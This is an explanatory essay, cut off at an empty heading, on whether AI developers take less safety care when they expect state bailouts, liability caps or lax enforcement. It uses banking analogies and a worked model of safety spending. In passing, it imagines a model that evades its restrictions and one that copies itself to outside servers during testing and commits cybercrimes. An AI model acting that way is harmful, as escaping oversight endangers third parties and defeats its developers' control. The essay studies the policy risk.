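# Moral hazard in AI developers' safety decisions when they expect state protection

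## What moral hazard is, and how a state can protect an AI developer

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists know it best from insurance and banking. In AI policy, the worry is about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If these companies expect a government to protect them, they may do less to prevent their systems from harming other people.

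Suppose a frontier developer has finished training a new model. Its safety staff have found that the model sometimes gets around its restrictions, and they ask for two more months of testing before release. They think there is a tail safety risk, meaning a small chance that the model causes very large harm to people outside the company, and that testing would make that chance smaller. During those two months, the company would forgo revenue, pay for staff and computing power, and perhaps lose its lead to a rival. Everything a developer gives up to lower the chance of harm, including time, counts as care. The managers are weighing a certain loss now against an unlikely but enormous one later, and their choice depends heavily on how much of the later loss they would bear. If they believe the state would keep the company alive after an accident, or would never penalise it, they have less reason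 to wait.

### From fire insurance to banks

A warehouse owner with no fire insurance has a strong reason to install sprinklers, because he would bear the loss from a fire. Once an insurer has promised to pay for the building, the sprinklers mostly save the insurer money, and the owner may put off buying them even if he is honest and doesn't want a fire. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes moral hazard as this weaker incentive to take care once the risk has passed to an insurer, and adds that the problem grows with the amount of cover.

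Insurers limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer, charging careless customers more, inspecting buildings, and refusing claims after gross negligence. Trout, who works at an AI underwriting company, mostly discusses when the benefits of such checks outweigh the harm done by the cover. A state that protects a company informally tends to do much less to limit moral hazard. Governments often charge nothing for their protection, and a company that pays no premium gets no discount for being careful.

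In banking, the people who stop taking care include the bank's lenders as well as its managers. Depositors are in effect lending money to their bank, and in the United States a federal agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), insures deposits up to $250,000. The FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) explains how this insurance can encourage risk-taking. Uninsured depositors who think their bank is taking too many risks will move their money unless the bank pays them more interest, and either response makes risk-taking costly for the bank. The agency calls this pressure depositor discipline. It is a form of market discipline, which also includes pressure from investors, other lenders, partners and customers. Insured depositors lose nothing if the bank fails, so they have little reason to look at what it does with their money. The bank can then make riskier loans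 without paying more for its funds, and the insurer bears much of the loss if the loans go bad.

The main purpose of deposit insurance is to stop bank runs, in which depositors all withdraw their money at once because they fear that the others will. Moral hazard is a drawback of this protection, but it doesn't make deposit insurance a mistake.

The state also doesn't have to put its promise in writing. The FDIC notes that some depositors with more than the insured amount may expect to get their money back anyway. Expected protection is what someone believes the state will do, whether or not the state does it. A developer that wrongly expects a rescue has the same reason to skimp on testing as one that expects it correctly. A government's intention to save a company would not affect the company's conduct if nobody there suspected it.

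### Who loses what when a company fails

Companies raise outside money mainly as equity or debt. Shareholders provide equity in return for part-ownership, and they get whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, which may be a great deal or nothing. Lenders provide debt, and the company owes them a fixed sum plus interest and no more, however well it does. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if the company owes more than it has, its creditors cannot claim the shareholders' personal assets.

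These rules make shareholders more willing than lenders to take risks, since shareholders collect most of the gains when a gamble succeeds. Shareholders with more of their own money in the bank lose more when a gamble fails. Capital requirements, which make banks fund themselves with a minimum amount of equity, can therefore offset some of the moral hazard that higher deposit insurance limits might bring, according to the FDIC.

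Suppose a hypothetical developer has assets of $100 billion and owes its lenders $40 billion, which leaves shareholders with $60 billion. Its model then does $150 billion of damage, and a court holds the company responsible for all of it. The company now owes $190 billion and has only $100 billion to pay it with. If lenders and victims share that money in proportion to what they are owed, lenders get about $21 billion and victims about $79 billion. Shareholders have then lost $60 billion, lenders about $19 billion, and victims about $71 billion. Even without state protection, almost half of the loss falls on victims, who had no say in the matter. A company that cannot pay for the harm it has caused is called judgment-proof.

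Real bankruptcies rank claims in more complicated ways than this. The sum also leaves out the profits the company would have made had it survived. Trout, following work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, counts those profits among owners' potential losses, and they could be most of the loss for a young company expected to become very profitable.

### The forms protection can take

A state can shift these losses in at least six ways.

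| Form | What the state does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Pays or lends money to a company that cannot meet its bills | Rescue |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay the company's lenders if the company does not | Rescue |
| State shareholding | Buys shares, which gives the company cash and makes the state a part-owner | Rescue |
| Limit on legal liability | Caps or abolishes the damages that victims can win in court | Forbearance |
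| Unenforced rules | Keeps the rules in force but does not investigate or punish breaches | Forbearance |
| Blocking other authorities' rules | Stops states, provinces or foreign governments from regulating the company | Forbearance |

Rescue means state money, guarantees or share purchases that keep a failing company going. Most people call this a bailout, which Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, similarly defines as government help designed to stop an enterprise in financial distress from failing. A bailout need not cost the state anything in the end. In 1979 the US Congress authorised guarantees on loans to the carmaker Chrysler. Chrysler repaid the loans early, and the government made a profit of $311 million on rights to buy Chrysler shares that it had taken as security. Block still counts this as a bailout, because taxpayers had carried a risk that commercial lenders had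 refused. That seems right for studying moral hazard too, since a company might become careless if it expects the state to pay when things go badly.

When a government buys shares in a healthy company, the company's lenders and managers may take the purchase as a sign of what the government would do in a crisis, even though the purchase itself is not a rescue.

Forbearance is a state's choice not to write or apply rules and penalties that would restrain a company. The term is narrower in finance. Legal Business' *Covid-19 and City regulators*, a guest comment on British financial regulation, uses it to mean regulators choosing not to enforce requirements on the firms they oversee. Rules for AI may not exist yet, so a government's decision never to write them also counts as forbearance.

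Block drew a similar distinction between overt bailouts, such as direct aid, loans and guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax breaks, trade barriers and relief from regulation. Her example of regulatory relief is a 1981 law in which Congress gave only steelmakers more time to meet air-pollution standards because the industry was in economic trouble. Her categories don't exactly match the ones used here. She counts a tax break for a failing company as covert, but here it is a rescue because it is state money. Her covert bailouts go to companies in distress, whereas a government can also show forbearance towards a thriving AI developer by not enforcing a rule.

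A government can limit a company's liability in two ways. It can cap what the company owes its victims and leave them to bear the rest, or it can cap the company's share and pay the remainder from public funds, roughly as the United States once did for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act. The difference matters a great deal to the victims but little to the company, which pays the capped amount either way.

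These measures can affect the hypothetical developer described earlier in different ways. If the state has guaranteed its debts, the lenders recover their missing $19 billion from taxpayers, but the shareholders still lose $60 billion and the victims still go without $71 billion in compensation. The guarantee doesn't reduce the shareholders' losses, so any effect on care must come before the accident, from lenders who lent at low interest rates without asking about safety. If the state has instead capped damages at $20 billion and pays nothing itself, the shareholders lose $20 billion rather than $60 billion, the lenders lose nothing, and the victims bear $130 billion. Which kind of protection weakens care more in practice also depends on how likely people think each one is, and on what rules and court judgments the developer would otherwise have faced.

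### Why anyone would expect help that nobody has promised

Governments find it very hard to refuse help after a disaster. Trout describes the state as society's insurer of last resort in practice, and argues that it cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry collapse or to leaving the victims of a catastrophe without relief. The resulting moral hazard is known as charity hazard, which some economists also call the Samaritan's dilemma.

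A government can also help a developer without giving it money directly. It might send emergency teams to contain the damage, pay relief to the victims, or steer favourable loans or contracts to the industry so that it recovers faster. If the government does not charge the developer for the emergency teams and relief, it has covered part of the cost of the developer's accident, even if nobody calls this a bailout.

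Trout names two conditions for charity hazard to arise with frontier AI. The possible accident has to be large enough to force an emergency government response, and people have to see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up afterwards. He adds that the more someone expects a serious AI accident to bring a harsh regulatory backlash, the less charity hazard they should expect.

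### Going bust and doing harm

Public debate about AI firms that are "too big to fail", meaning that the government could not let them collapse, usually concerns money. A typical example is *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, a US think tank. Scherer argues that AI companies are borrowing and spending far more than their revenues can support, that their accounts hide some of the danger, and that Washington should refuse to rescue them when the bubble bursts. Whether or not he is right about the bubble, the losses he has in mind would fall on shareholders, lenders, workers and taxpayers, and could all occur without any AI system hurting anyone.

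Safety risk is the chance that a developer's AI systems harm other people. Trout gives the example of a coding agent that introduces a bug into a customer's core software and causes widespread shutdowns. A more worrying example is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing, before its release, and commits several major cybercrimes before its makers shut it down. The coding agent's customer can switch suppliers or insist on better testing in the next contract. The victims of the cybercrimes were never customers and have no such leverage, so they depend heavily on courts and regulators.

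A developer could have no debt at all and a reckless approach to testing, or be close to bankruptcy with a harmless product. For protection against bankruptcy to affect safety, several things have to be true together:

- An accident has to be able to hurt the company in the first place, through damages, fines or lost customers. If harm to strangers would cost the developer nothing even without the state's help, protection has nothing to take away.
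- The rescue has to extend to a company that is failing because of an accident. A government might well save a developer that had overspent on data centres and close down one whose model had killed people.
- The rescue has to benefit the people who decide about testing, or people who could put pressure on them. If the government repays the lenders, wipes out the shareholders and sacks the managers, the managers have no obvious reason to relax. The lenders do, and they may stop asking questions.
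- Those people have to expect all this at the time of the decision, and the loss they expect to avoid has to be big enough to tip it. Two months of delay may look unaffordable for reasons that have nothing to do with the state.

A rescue guarantee could even make a developer more careful. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout reports it, a company that mainly fears failing because of poor profits spends too little on care, since every dollar spent on care makes that failure more likely. A company that mainly fears failing because of an accident may spend more than is ideal. So a guarantee that covers only failure from poor profits relieves the pressure to cut corners and leaves the fear of accidents in place. If it also covers failure from accidents, care will probably fall.

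Forbearance affects a developer's incentives more directly. A cap on damages or an unenforced testing rule reduces the consequences of causing harm, even for a developer that is nowhere near bankruptcy. This matters only if the rule or penalty would otherwise have influenced the developer's decisions.

There are roughly three views on how state protection affects AI developers. Some people think that developers who expect protection will take less care and release riskier systems, much as protected banks might make riskier loans, and they support this with a model of how a developer chooses its level of care. Others think the comparison with banks fails because AI developers differ in how they raise money, what they stand to lose and how a government would treat them after a disaster. A third group thinks state protection is a secondary matter, since competition and limited liability would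 lead developers to take too little care even if every government credibly promised never to help them.

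## The case that protected developers will take more safety risk

Trout makes this case most directly, starting from the claim that governments cannot convincingly promise to withhold help from frontier developers. A government would like every developer to believe this promise before any accident. After an accident, the promise has already failed to prevent the harm, and keeping it would mean letting an important company collapse during an emergency. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, since the government benefits from making the promise but would later do better to break it. A developer that foresees this won't believe the promise.

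Trout counts charity hazard among the things that can lead companies to take less care towards other people than would be best for society, although he puts more emphasis on competition. His two conditions for charity hazard concern the size of the possible accident and the importance of the industry.

He thinks frontier AI qualifies on the size of a possible accident until more of the catastrophes that experts warn about can be ruled out. His examples include criminals using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) causing mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. He is a little less sure about importance, but thinks the industry increasingly qualifies because US administrations of both parties have come to treat it as critical to national security and the economy.

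There is little evidence that governments protect companies when somebody is clearly to blame. Trout briefly examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the state gave quite limited help. The companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but eventually repaid the money. The spill is a weak guide to what a government would do for an industry it thought it couldn't replace, because the United States had plenty of other oil companies.

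### Why a government might feel unable to lose these companies

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review of general-purpose AI, only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and sectors such as finance and healthcare increasingly rely on the same handful of systems. A flaw in one widely used model could therefore disrupt several industries at once. This dependence bears on both of Trout's conditions, since it makes a possible accident larger and the company harder to close afterwards. A government that shut the company down would also cut off the hospitals and banks that use its models.

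Governments may also go easy on developers before anything has gone wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they increasingly see AI development as economically and strategically important. They may have to choose between advancing their own country's AI and imposing safety measures that would slow it down, particularly if they think other countries are not imposing similar ones. A developer that sees a government struggling with this choice could reasonably expect some leniency. The report also concludes that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. But it attributes their weak incentives to competition, unclear legal liability and harm falling on third parties, all of which would make developers less careful even if they expected nothing from the state.

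Developers also have reasons to encourage the idea that they are indispensable. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Anton Leicht argues that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout. AI companies depend on favourable government treatment on matters such as data use, lawsuits, energy and building permits. If politicians believe that OpenAI's collapse would bring down the stock market and the many companies that have signed deals with it, they will hesitate to withdraw that treatment. Seeming too big to fail also reassures investors who worry about a bubble.

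Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. He argues that governments usually rescue companies to protect jobs or strategic value, but OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would make AI look less strategically vital. He thinks the impression that OpenAI might be rescued worked best while nobody spelled it out. When OpenAI's chief financial officer floated a federal "backstop" in November 2025, the White House ruled out a bailout, and Leicht thinks the company lost that useful ambiguity.

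He makes no claim about safety, though his reasoning extends to it fairly easily. A government that fears causing a crash by withdrawing support might also fear causing one by fining a developer heavily or blocking a release. However, a company could encourage investors to expect a rescue without expecting one itself, and any effect on safety would then have to come through the investors.

Scherer's report for the Open Markets Institute is also about money. He argues that bailouts encourage excessive risk-taking and so make worse crises more likely, citing the US rescues of 2008, which escalated from the investment bank Bear Stearns to Wall Street as a whole. He also denies that the AI industry is strategically important or vital to the US economy. The administrations Trout describes take the opposite view, and charity hazard depends on what officials believe, even if they are mistaken.

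*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), by contrast, deals directly with harm to others. It studies liability for AI harms that cross borders and discusses schemes in which the state helps to compensate victims. Such schemes risk making the public pay for losses while companies keep the profits, which raises concerns about moral hazard and could start a race to the bottom in AI regulation.

An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, similarly described private profits and socialised harms, and concluded that developers underinvest in safety. The expert argued that a developer whose AI caused a loss of control or human extinction would never have to answer for the casualties, which doesn't depend on state protection.

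Leicht and Scherer help explain why developers might expect protection, and Trout explains why that expectation could make them less careful with other people's safety.

### How a developer chooses its level of care

A small calculation makes the argument more precise. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows how much a billion dollars of testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

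Let s be what the developer spends on safety, in billions of dollars, and let p be the probability of a severe accident. If the developer spends nothing, p is 5%. Spending lowers it as follows:

p = 0.05 × e^(−s)

In this formula, e is about 2.718, and every $0.69 billion of spending halves the remaining risk. The first $0.69 billion lowers the probability from 5% to 2.5%, and the next lowers it to 1.25%, so each additional $0.69 billion lowers the probability by less.

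Let L be what the accident would cost the developer itself, also in billions, through damages, fines, lost customers and lost future profits. Harm to victims counts towards L only if the developer has to pay for it. Finally, let f be the share of L that the developer expects to escape because of the state. The developer chooses s to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

s + p × (1 − f) × L

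The s is the certain cost of care, and the rest is the loss the developer expects to bear, weighted by its probability. Spending more raises one and lowers the other. It is worth spending another dollar as long as doing so cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. With this formula, an extra dollar cuts the expected loss by p × (1 − f) × L dollars, because p falls in proportion to its own size. The developer stops when that saving has shrunk to exactly one dollar, which gives

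p = 1 / ((1 − f) × L)

Suppose that L is 200 and that the developer expects no protection, so f is 0. It accepts an accident probability of 1/200, or 0.5%, and spends $2.30 billion on safety. Now suppose it expects to escape half the loss. If it still spent $2.30 billion, the last dollar would reduce its expected loss by only 50 cents, so it cuts its spending to $1.61 billion, and the probability of an accident doubles to 1%.

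| Share of the loss the developer expects to escape | Loss it expects to bear ($bn) | Safety spending ($bn) | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 2.30 | 0.5% |
| 25% | 150 | 2.01 | 0.67% |
| 50% | 100 | 1.61 | 1% |
| 75% | 50 | 0.92 | 2% |
| 90% | 20 | 0 | 5% |

Halving the loss the developer expects to bear doubles the probability of an accident, whatever the size of L, until the developer stops spending on safety. In this example, it stops once it expects to escape 90% of the loss, so protection beyond that point would not change its behavior.

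The cut in safety spending can be small compared with the resulting increase in expected harm. Suppose the accident would also do $1 trillion of uncompensated damage to outsiders. When the developer goes from expecting no protection to expecting to escape half its loss, it spends about $0.7 billion less on safety, and the expected harm to outsiders rises from $5 billion to $10 billion.

### Belief, and care that outsiders cannot see

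The developer's choice of risk depends on the protection it expects, not on what the state actually does. If it expects to escape half of a $200 billion loss, it releases a system with a 1% chance of disaster, even if the government later refuses to help and the company bears the full loss. If the government secretly decided to save the company, the probability would stay at 0.5%, because the developer would not expect the help.

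Even a vague hope of state help could noticeably reduce a developer's care. If the developer cares only about its average loss, a 50% chance of escaping the whole loss has the same effect as a guarantee of escaping half.

The same calculation can account for Trout's caveat that an expected regulatory backlash makes charity hazard less likely. Suppose a backlash would add $200 billion to the developer's losses, raising L to 400, and the developer still expects to escape half of the total. It then expects to bear $200 billion, as it would with neither protection nor backlash, and again spends $2.30 billion.

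A state could also cancel the effect by charging developers for its protection, provided the charge equalled the expected cost of the help and fell when a developer took more care. A flat fee would not change safety spending, because a company would pay the same however careful it was. Trout reports that the US programmes backing terrorism insurance and nuclear power plants have charged essentially flat rates.

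The state can set a premium that rewards care only if it can observe that care. Even insurers cannot fully observe how much effort their customers make or how likely they are to have accidents, a difficulty that Trout traces to the work of the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose that regulators can verify and require $1 billion of a developer's safety spending, such as a set of standard tests, and that a dollar of visible care does as much good as a dollar of hidden care. An unprotected developer voluntarily adds $1.30 billion of hidden care. One that expects to escape half its loss still spends the required $1 billion but adds only $0.61 billion, less than half as much.

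At an AI company, the safety decisions that outsiders can't see could include how long a team keeps looking for failures after the standard tests come back clean, whether anyone follows up an odd result, and how much computing power the safety researchers get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they do not disclose much of this information. They also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders couldn't easily detect a drop in care from the accident record either, because a release with a 1% chance of disaster would still go well 99 times in 100.

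### When every developer expects help together

Developers might also expect a government to be more forgiving if they have all taken the same risk than if only one of them has.

The idea of collective moral hazard comes from a 2012 paper on bank rescues by the economists Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole. Some kinds of help, such as keeping interest rates low, cost the government roughly the same however many banks they save. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), a review of research on financial risk, summarises their argument that such help is therefore more efficient when many banks fail at once. A bank that gets into trouble alone may get nothing, so each bank is better off taking the same risks as the others. *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts* (2025) credits Farhi and Tirole with showing that poorly targeted support makes banks' risk-taking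 more alike and can lead to more than one stable outcome.

An AI developer might take more safety risk if it expects its rivals to do the same. Suppose one developer skips a month of testing while its rivals do not, and an accident follows. The government can cite the rivals as proof that the company should have known better, and can punish it without losing the industry. If every developer skipped the month, a proper punishment would hit all of them, and the government may decide that the damage to the industry would be too great. Suppose a developer expects to bear the full loss if it alone was careless, but only half if every developer was. It would spend $2.30 billion on safety if it expected its rivals to be careful, and $1.61 billion if it expected them to be careless. Either level of spending can persist across the industry without any agreement between the companies. Once the others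 have cut back, a developer that kept spending $2.30 billion would be about $0.2 billion worse off on average.

This probably fits forbearance better than rescue. A government can buy shares in one company and let a rival fail, but a cap on damages or a decision not to enforce a testing rule usually covers everyone. The difference is smaller if the companies' fortunes are closely linked. Leicht doubts that OpenAI could fail while the rest of the industry survived, since the same deals and investor confidence support them all. If so, even cash for one company would help its rivals.

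AI accidents are less closely linked than bank losses, which tend to arrive together in a recession. One developer's model could cause a disaster while every other model worked safely. But the 2026 safety review notes that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways, so a flaw that one company's tests missed might turn up in its rivals' products. A careful company also has a reason to avoid the failures of its rivals, because it could pick up their customers.

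### What the argument needs to be true

The calculation treats care as a pure cost, but safer products may also sell better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that bear costs when an AI system they use is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Suppose every dollar spent on care brought back 30 cents in higher fees. Without protection, the developer would reduce the probability of an accident to 0.35% instead of 0.5%. If it expected to escape half the loss, it would accept 0.7%. Customer demand would lower the risk in both cases, but protection would still double it. The effect of protection would be smaller if customers cared so much about safety that the developer's own accident losses no longer affected its decisions. That is more plausible for harm to customers themselves than for harm to strangers.

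The calculation also holds L fixed while f changes. But government support might make a developer's future more valuable, which would give it more to lose. Economists call this the value effect. If protection doubled L and halved the share of it that the developer bore, care would not change. The calculation also leaves out rivals, who might push a company to move faster if it could lose its lead through a month's delay. And a formula cannot settle how strongly real companies respond to protection. Studies of guaranteed banks are better evidence on that question.

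Above all, the argument assumes that managers respond to L. A company's losses fall on its owners, but its managers decide how long to test. Trout cites sociological research which finds that managers frequently resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profits. They have to satisfy investors who watch quarterly earnings, and they hold their posts for only a few years, so a rare accident will probably happen after they leave. Some executives, however, may dread causing deaths, which no government can compensate them for, and they would behave as though f were lower than the company's finances suggest.

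Suppose managers act as though the accident would cost the company $40 billion, when it would really cost $200 billion. Without protection, they spend $0.69 billion on safety and accept a 2.5% chance of an accident. If they expect to escape half the loss, they spend nothing and the chance is 5%, so protection still doubles the risk. If they act as though the accident would cost $20 billion or less, they spend nothing even without protection, so convincing them that no help would come wouldn't make them more careful.

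## The case that the comparison with banks fails

Banks have three features that make state guarantees dangerous, and AI developers may share none of them. A bank's losses are in money, which the state can replace. Lenders supply most of a bank's funds, and they stop checking on it once the state promises to repay them. One bank's failure can also bring down others, so governments feel obliged to step in. State protection might even give AI developers a reason to take more care.

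### Losses that money cannot repair

A government can fully compensate depositors when a bank fails, but it can't do the same for people whom an AI system has helped to kill. Moral hazard requires a loss that somebody else can bear, and nobody can bear a death on the victim's behalf, so the prospect of state protection should not reassure a developer that fears causing mass casualties. Human extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave no government to pay for a rescue and no company to receive one. This argument has no clear author. Trout comes near it when he notes that nobody could commercially insure against risks that could end humanity, but he doesn't conclude that moral hazard disappears.

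The argument is mistaken because a developer decides how much to spend on safety based on what an accident would cost the developer itself, not on what the victims would lose. Suppose its model helps a criminal group kill 10,000 people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more in safety policy, so these deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion. The state cannot bring anyone back, but it can cap the damages the company owes at $20 billion. If a court would otherwise have made the company pay the full $100 billion, and the company had nothing else to lose, the formula in the previous section implies that a developer expecting the cap would cut its safety spending from $1.61 billion to zero. The probability of the accident would then rise from 1% to 5%.

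A more persuasive version of the argument is political. Voters might not forgive a government that protected a company after its product had killed thousands of people, and a developer that foresees this would expect punishment. But the argument holds only if people know whom to blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Investigators might need years to trace an engineered epidemic to one company's model, and might never succeed.

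Extinction is a harder case because the company would not survive it either. Developers would have their own lives at stake and could expect no help, which ought to make them careful, but their lives are only a tiny part of the loss. At $10 million a life, Jones calculates, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Avoiding a 1% risk of extinction would therefore be worth $500 million to the staff of a hypothetical developer with 5,000 employees. For about 340 million Americans it would be worth $34 trillion, or 68,000 times as much, without counting people in other countries.

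Fear of death could still lead a company to spend more on safety than these figures imply, because executives would be protecting their own lives mostly with shareholders' money. But *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, ideology and even scientific discovery. Some developers might accept a small chance of dying if they thought the potential gain was large enough.

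Fear of death can also restrain developers less when they have rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever of them caused it. The model concerns the timing of deployment, but a simplified example shows the logic. Suppose that the first to deploy wins a prize worth 100 if all goes well, and that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe costing each player 10,000. Deploying first is then worth 90 − 1,000, or −910, on average, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −1,000. Deploying first is better by 90, and would be even if the catastrophe cost 10 million. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because each player expects to face the same risk either way.

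This result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If both players held back, neither would run the risk. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas his are already in it. According to Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones sees a similar trap in the real industry. Jones thinks each lab keeps racing because it expects the same outcome even if it slows down, and because it thinks it may be safer than the others.

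None of this involves state protection, so it supports the claim that moral hazard has little to do with extinction risk. But protection could still affect that risk indirectly. Tan argues that liability can deter a reckless release even though no court could enforce it after an extinction. When deploying a system, a developer cannot reliably tell whether a failure would be survivable, and in Tan's account both kinds of disaster stem from the same failure to align the system with human goals. Fear of liability for a survivable disaster therefore also discourages releases that risk extinction. A state that waived liability for survivable accidents would weaken that deterrent. Trout similarly expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce existential risk, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

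### Lenders and shareholders as watchers

A state guarantee affects a bank mainly through its lenders, and banks have many lenders. In *OpenAI isn't too big to fail — and Big Tech would be fine with that*, a November 2025 MarketWatch column quoted at length by Mind Matters, the economist Gary Smith wrote that at the time of the 2008 crisis, commercial banks had leverage ratios above 10 and investment banks had ratios of 30 to 40. At 10 to 1, shareholders have put up only $1 of every $10 in assets, so a 10% fall in their value bankrupts the firm. At 40 to 1, a 2.5% fall is enough. According to Smith, most big technology companies have little or no leverage.

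Smith was writing about financial crises, and the argument about safety that can be built on his figures has no clear author. According to this argument, when the state guarantees the debts of a bank leveraged 10 to 1, the creditors who supplied nine-tenths of its money stop monitoring it. An AI developer gets most of its money from shareholders, and a government may wipe them out when it rescues the company. Shareholders who expect to lose everything after an accident, with or without a rescue, have no reason to care less about safety when they expect one.

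The trouble with this argument is that shareholders may want to take risks that lenders would refuse. Consider again the hypothetical developer with $100 billion in assets, $40 billion of debt and no state protection. Suppose it could release a model early, with a 90% chance of earning an extra $15 billion and a 10% chance that the model does $150 billion of damage. As before, the accident would cost shareholders $60 billion, lenders $19 billion and victims $71 billion.

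| Who | Average gain or loss from early release ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | +7.5 |
| Lenders | −1.9 |
| Victims | −7.1 |
| Everyone together | −1.5 |

Shareholders favour the early release even though the accident would wipe them out. They watch the company closely, but for their own sake, and most of the remaining damage falls on strangers. Lenders have more reason to object, because they gain nothing if the gamble succeeds. They could compensate for the risk by charging about $2.1 billion more in interest, which they would collect only if the company survived. Shareholders' average gain would then fall to $5.6 billion, so they would still favour the early release.

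The critics have a point about lenders. If the state guaranteed this company's debts, lenders would no longer charge the extra interest, but that would make the gamble worth only $1.9 billion more to shareholders on average. Guarantees matter more for a company that borrows more. If this company owed $70 billion instead of $40 billion, the guarantee would be worth $3.8 billion to shareholders.

AI companies increasingly borrow to pay for data centres and chips, which makes them more like banks. In late 2025, Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* reported that Nvidia chips served as collateral for billions of dollars of loans. But these lenders may not care much about safety. A lender that can seize and sell the chips when a borrower fails has more reason to follow the price of chips than the borrower's safety testing. It would worry about an accident mainly if it expected the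 accident to reduce demand for chips everywhere.

Lenders can also become careless without state protection. The Open Markets Institute report describes how, before the 2008 crisis, mortgage lenders earned fees for making loans and then sold the loans to banks. They kept lending to people who plainly could not repay, because the buyer of the loan would bear the loss. If the original lenders to AI companies sold on their loans in the same way, they would already have little reason to ask about accidents, so a state guarantee would do less to reduce their caution.

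A rescue also might not wipe out the shareholders. A government could lend the company money or buy new shares at a generous price, and the existing shareholders would keep some of their investment. Leicht thinks the prospect of a bailout reassures investors, but it would reassure shareholders only if they expected this kind of rescue.

Forbearance doesn't depend on lenders. With damages capped at $20 billion, as in the earlier example, shareholders' average gain from early release would rise from $7.5 billion to $11.5 billion, an increase about twice the benefit they would get from a guarantee of the company's debts. Financing by shareholders therefore makes developers less like banks in rescues, but it makes a cap on damages more tempting because shareholders get most of the benefit.

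### Whether one developer's failure would spread

Governments rescue banks partly because one bank's failure can cause others to fail. David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar, argued in November 2025 that AI is different. He ruled out a federal bailout and said that the United States had at least five major frontier model companies. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote, in a post that WMBD Radio reported. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote that if OpenAI made a mistake it couldn't fix, it should fail, and other companies would keep serving customers.

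Smith argues that OpenAI's creditors mostly have plenty of their own capital and could absorb the loss if it defaulted. A highly leveraged bank, by contrast, can fail when one large borrower defaults, and its own lenders may be just as fragile.

If critics of the comparison with banks are right, a government can refuse to rescue a failed AI developer without much harm, because four other companies could take over its customers and staff. The problem of time inconsistency would then largely disappear. Developers would believe the government's promise not to rescue them, and would take as much care as if the state had never been able to help.

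Some financial analysts think a failure would spread anyway. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that an OpenAI crisis could freeze the interlocking deals between AI companies. Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser now at the investment manager PGIM, argued that Microsoft and Meta were rushing to buy chips for fear of falling behind. If OpenAI stumbled, he said, that fear would vanish, demand for chips would drop, and lenders' collateral would be worth much less. This could happen even if, as Smith says, the technology companies themselves had little debt.

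However, Singh expected contagion without expecting a government rescue. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted as a dissenting voice in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, thinks a rescue is more likely than Singh does. He argues that public money and bailouts are the natural endpoint if politicians regard the AI race against China as existential. Sacks's point about the five companies doesn't fully rebut this, because all five are American and a government focused on competing with China might be unwilling to lose even one of them, particularly the leader.

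These disputes are mostly about running out of money, and a safety disaster could spread differently. Trout compares the AI industry with nuclear power, where one company's accident damaged the reputation of all the others. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear companies realised they were "hostages of each other". When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, embarrassing details emerged, and other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies uninvolved in the accident. Rivals cannot take a failed company's place if the public no longer trusts any of them.

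The nuclear precedent complicates both sides' arguments. An accident that threatened the entire AI industry would make Sacks's promise much harder to keep, since no American company would be left unharmed to replace the one at fault. Yet the governments in these cases responded with restrictions that hurt the industry's profits, so a developer that studied them might expect a backlash and take more care. Trout adds that each company has an incentive to let its competitors protect the industry's shared reputation. If an accident would destroy $200 billion of value at each of five developers, a developer that considers only its own losses counts $200 billion of the $1 trillion total. Under the earlier formula, it would accept a 0.5% chance of an accident, whereas a single owner of all five would accept 0.1%.

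Rivals make a government's refusal to rescue one company more believable, especially if that company has simply spent too much. They do much less to rule out forbearance, which usually covers the whole industry, so a company can benefit without being irreplaceable.

### Protection that gives a company more to lose

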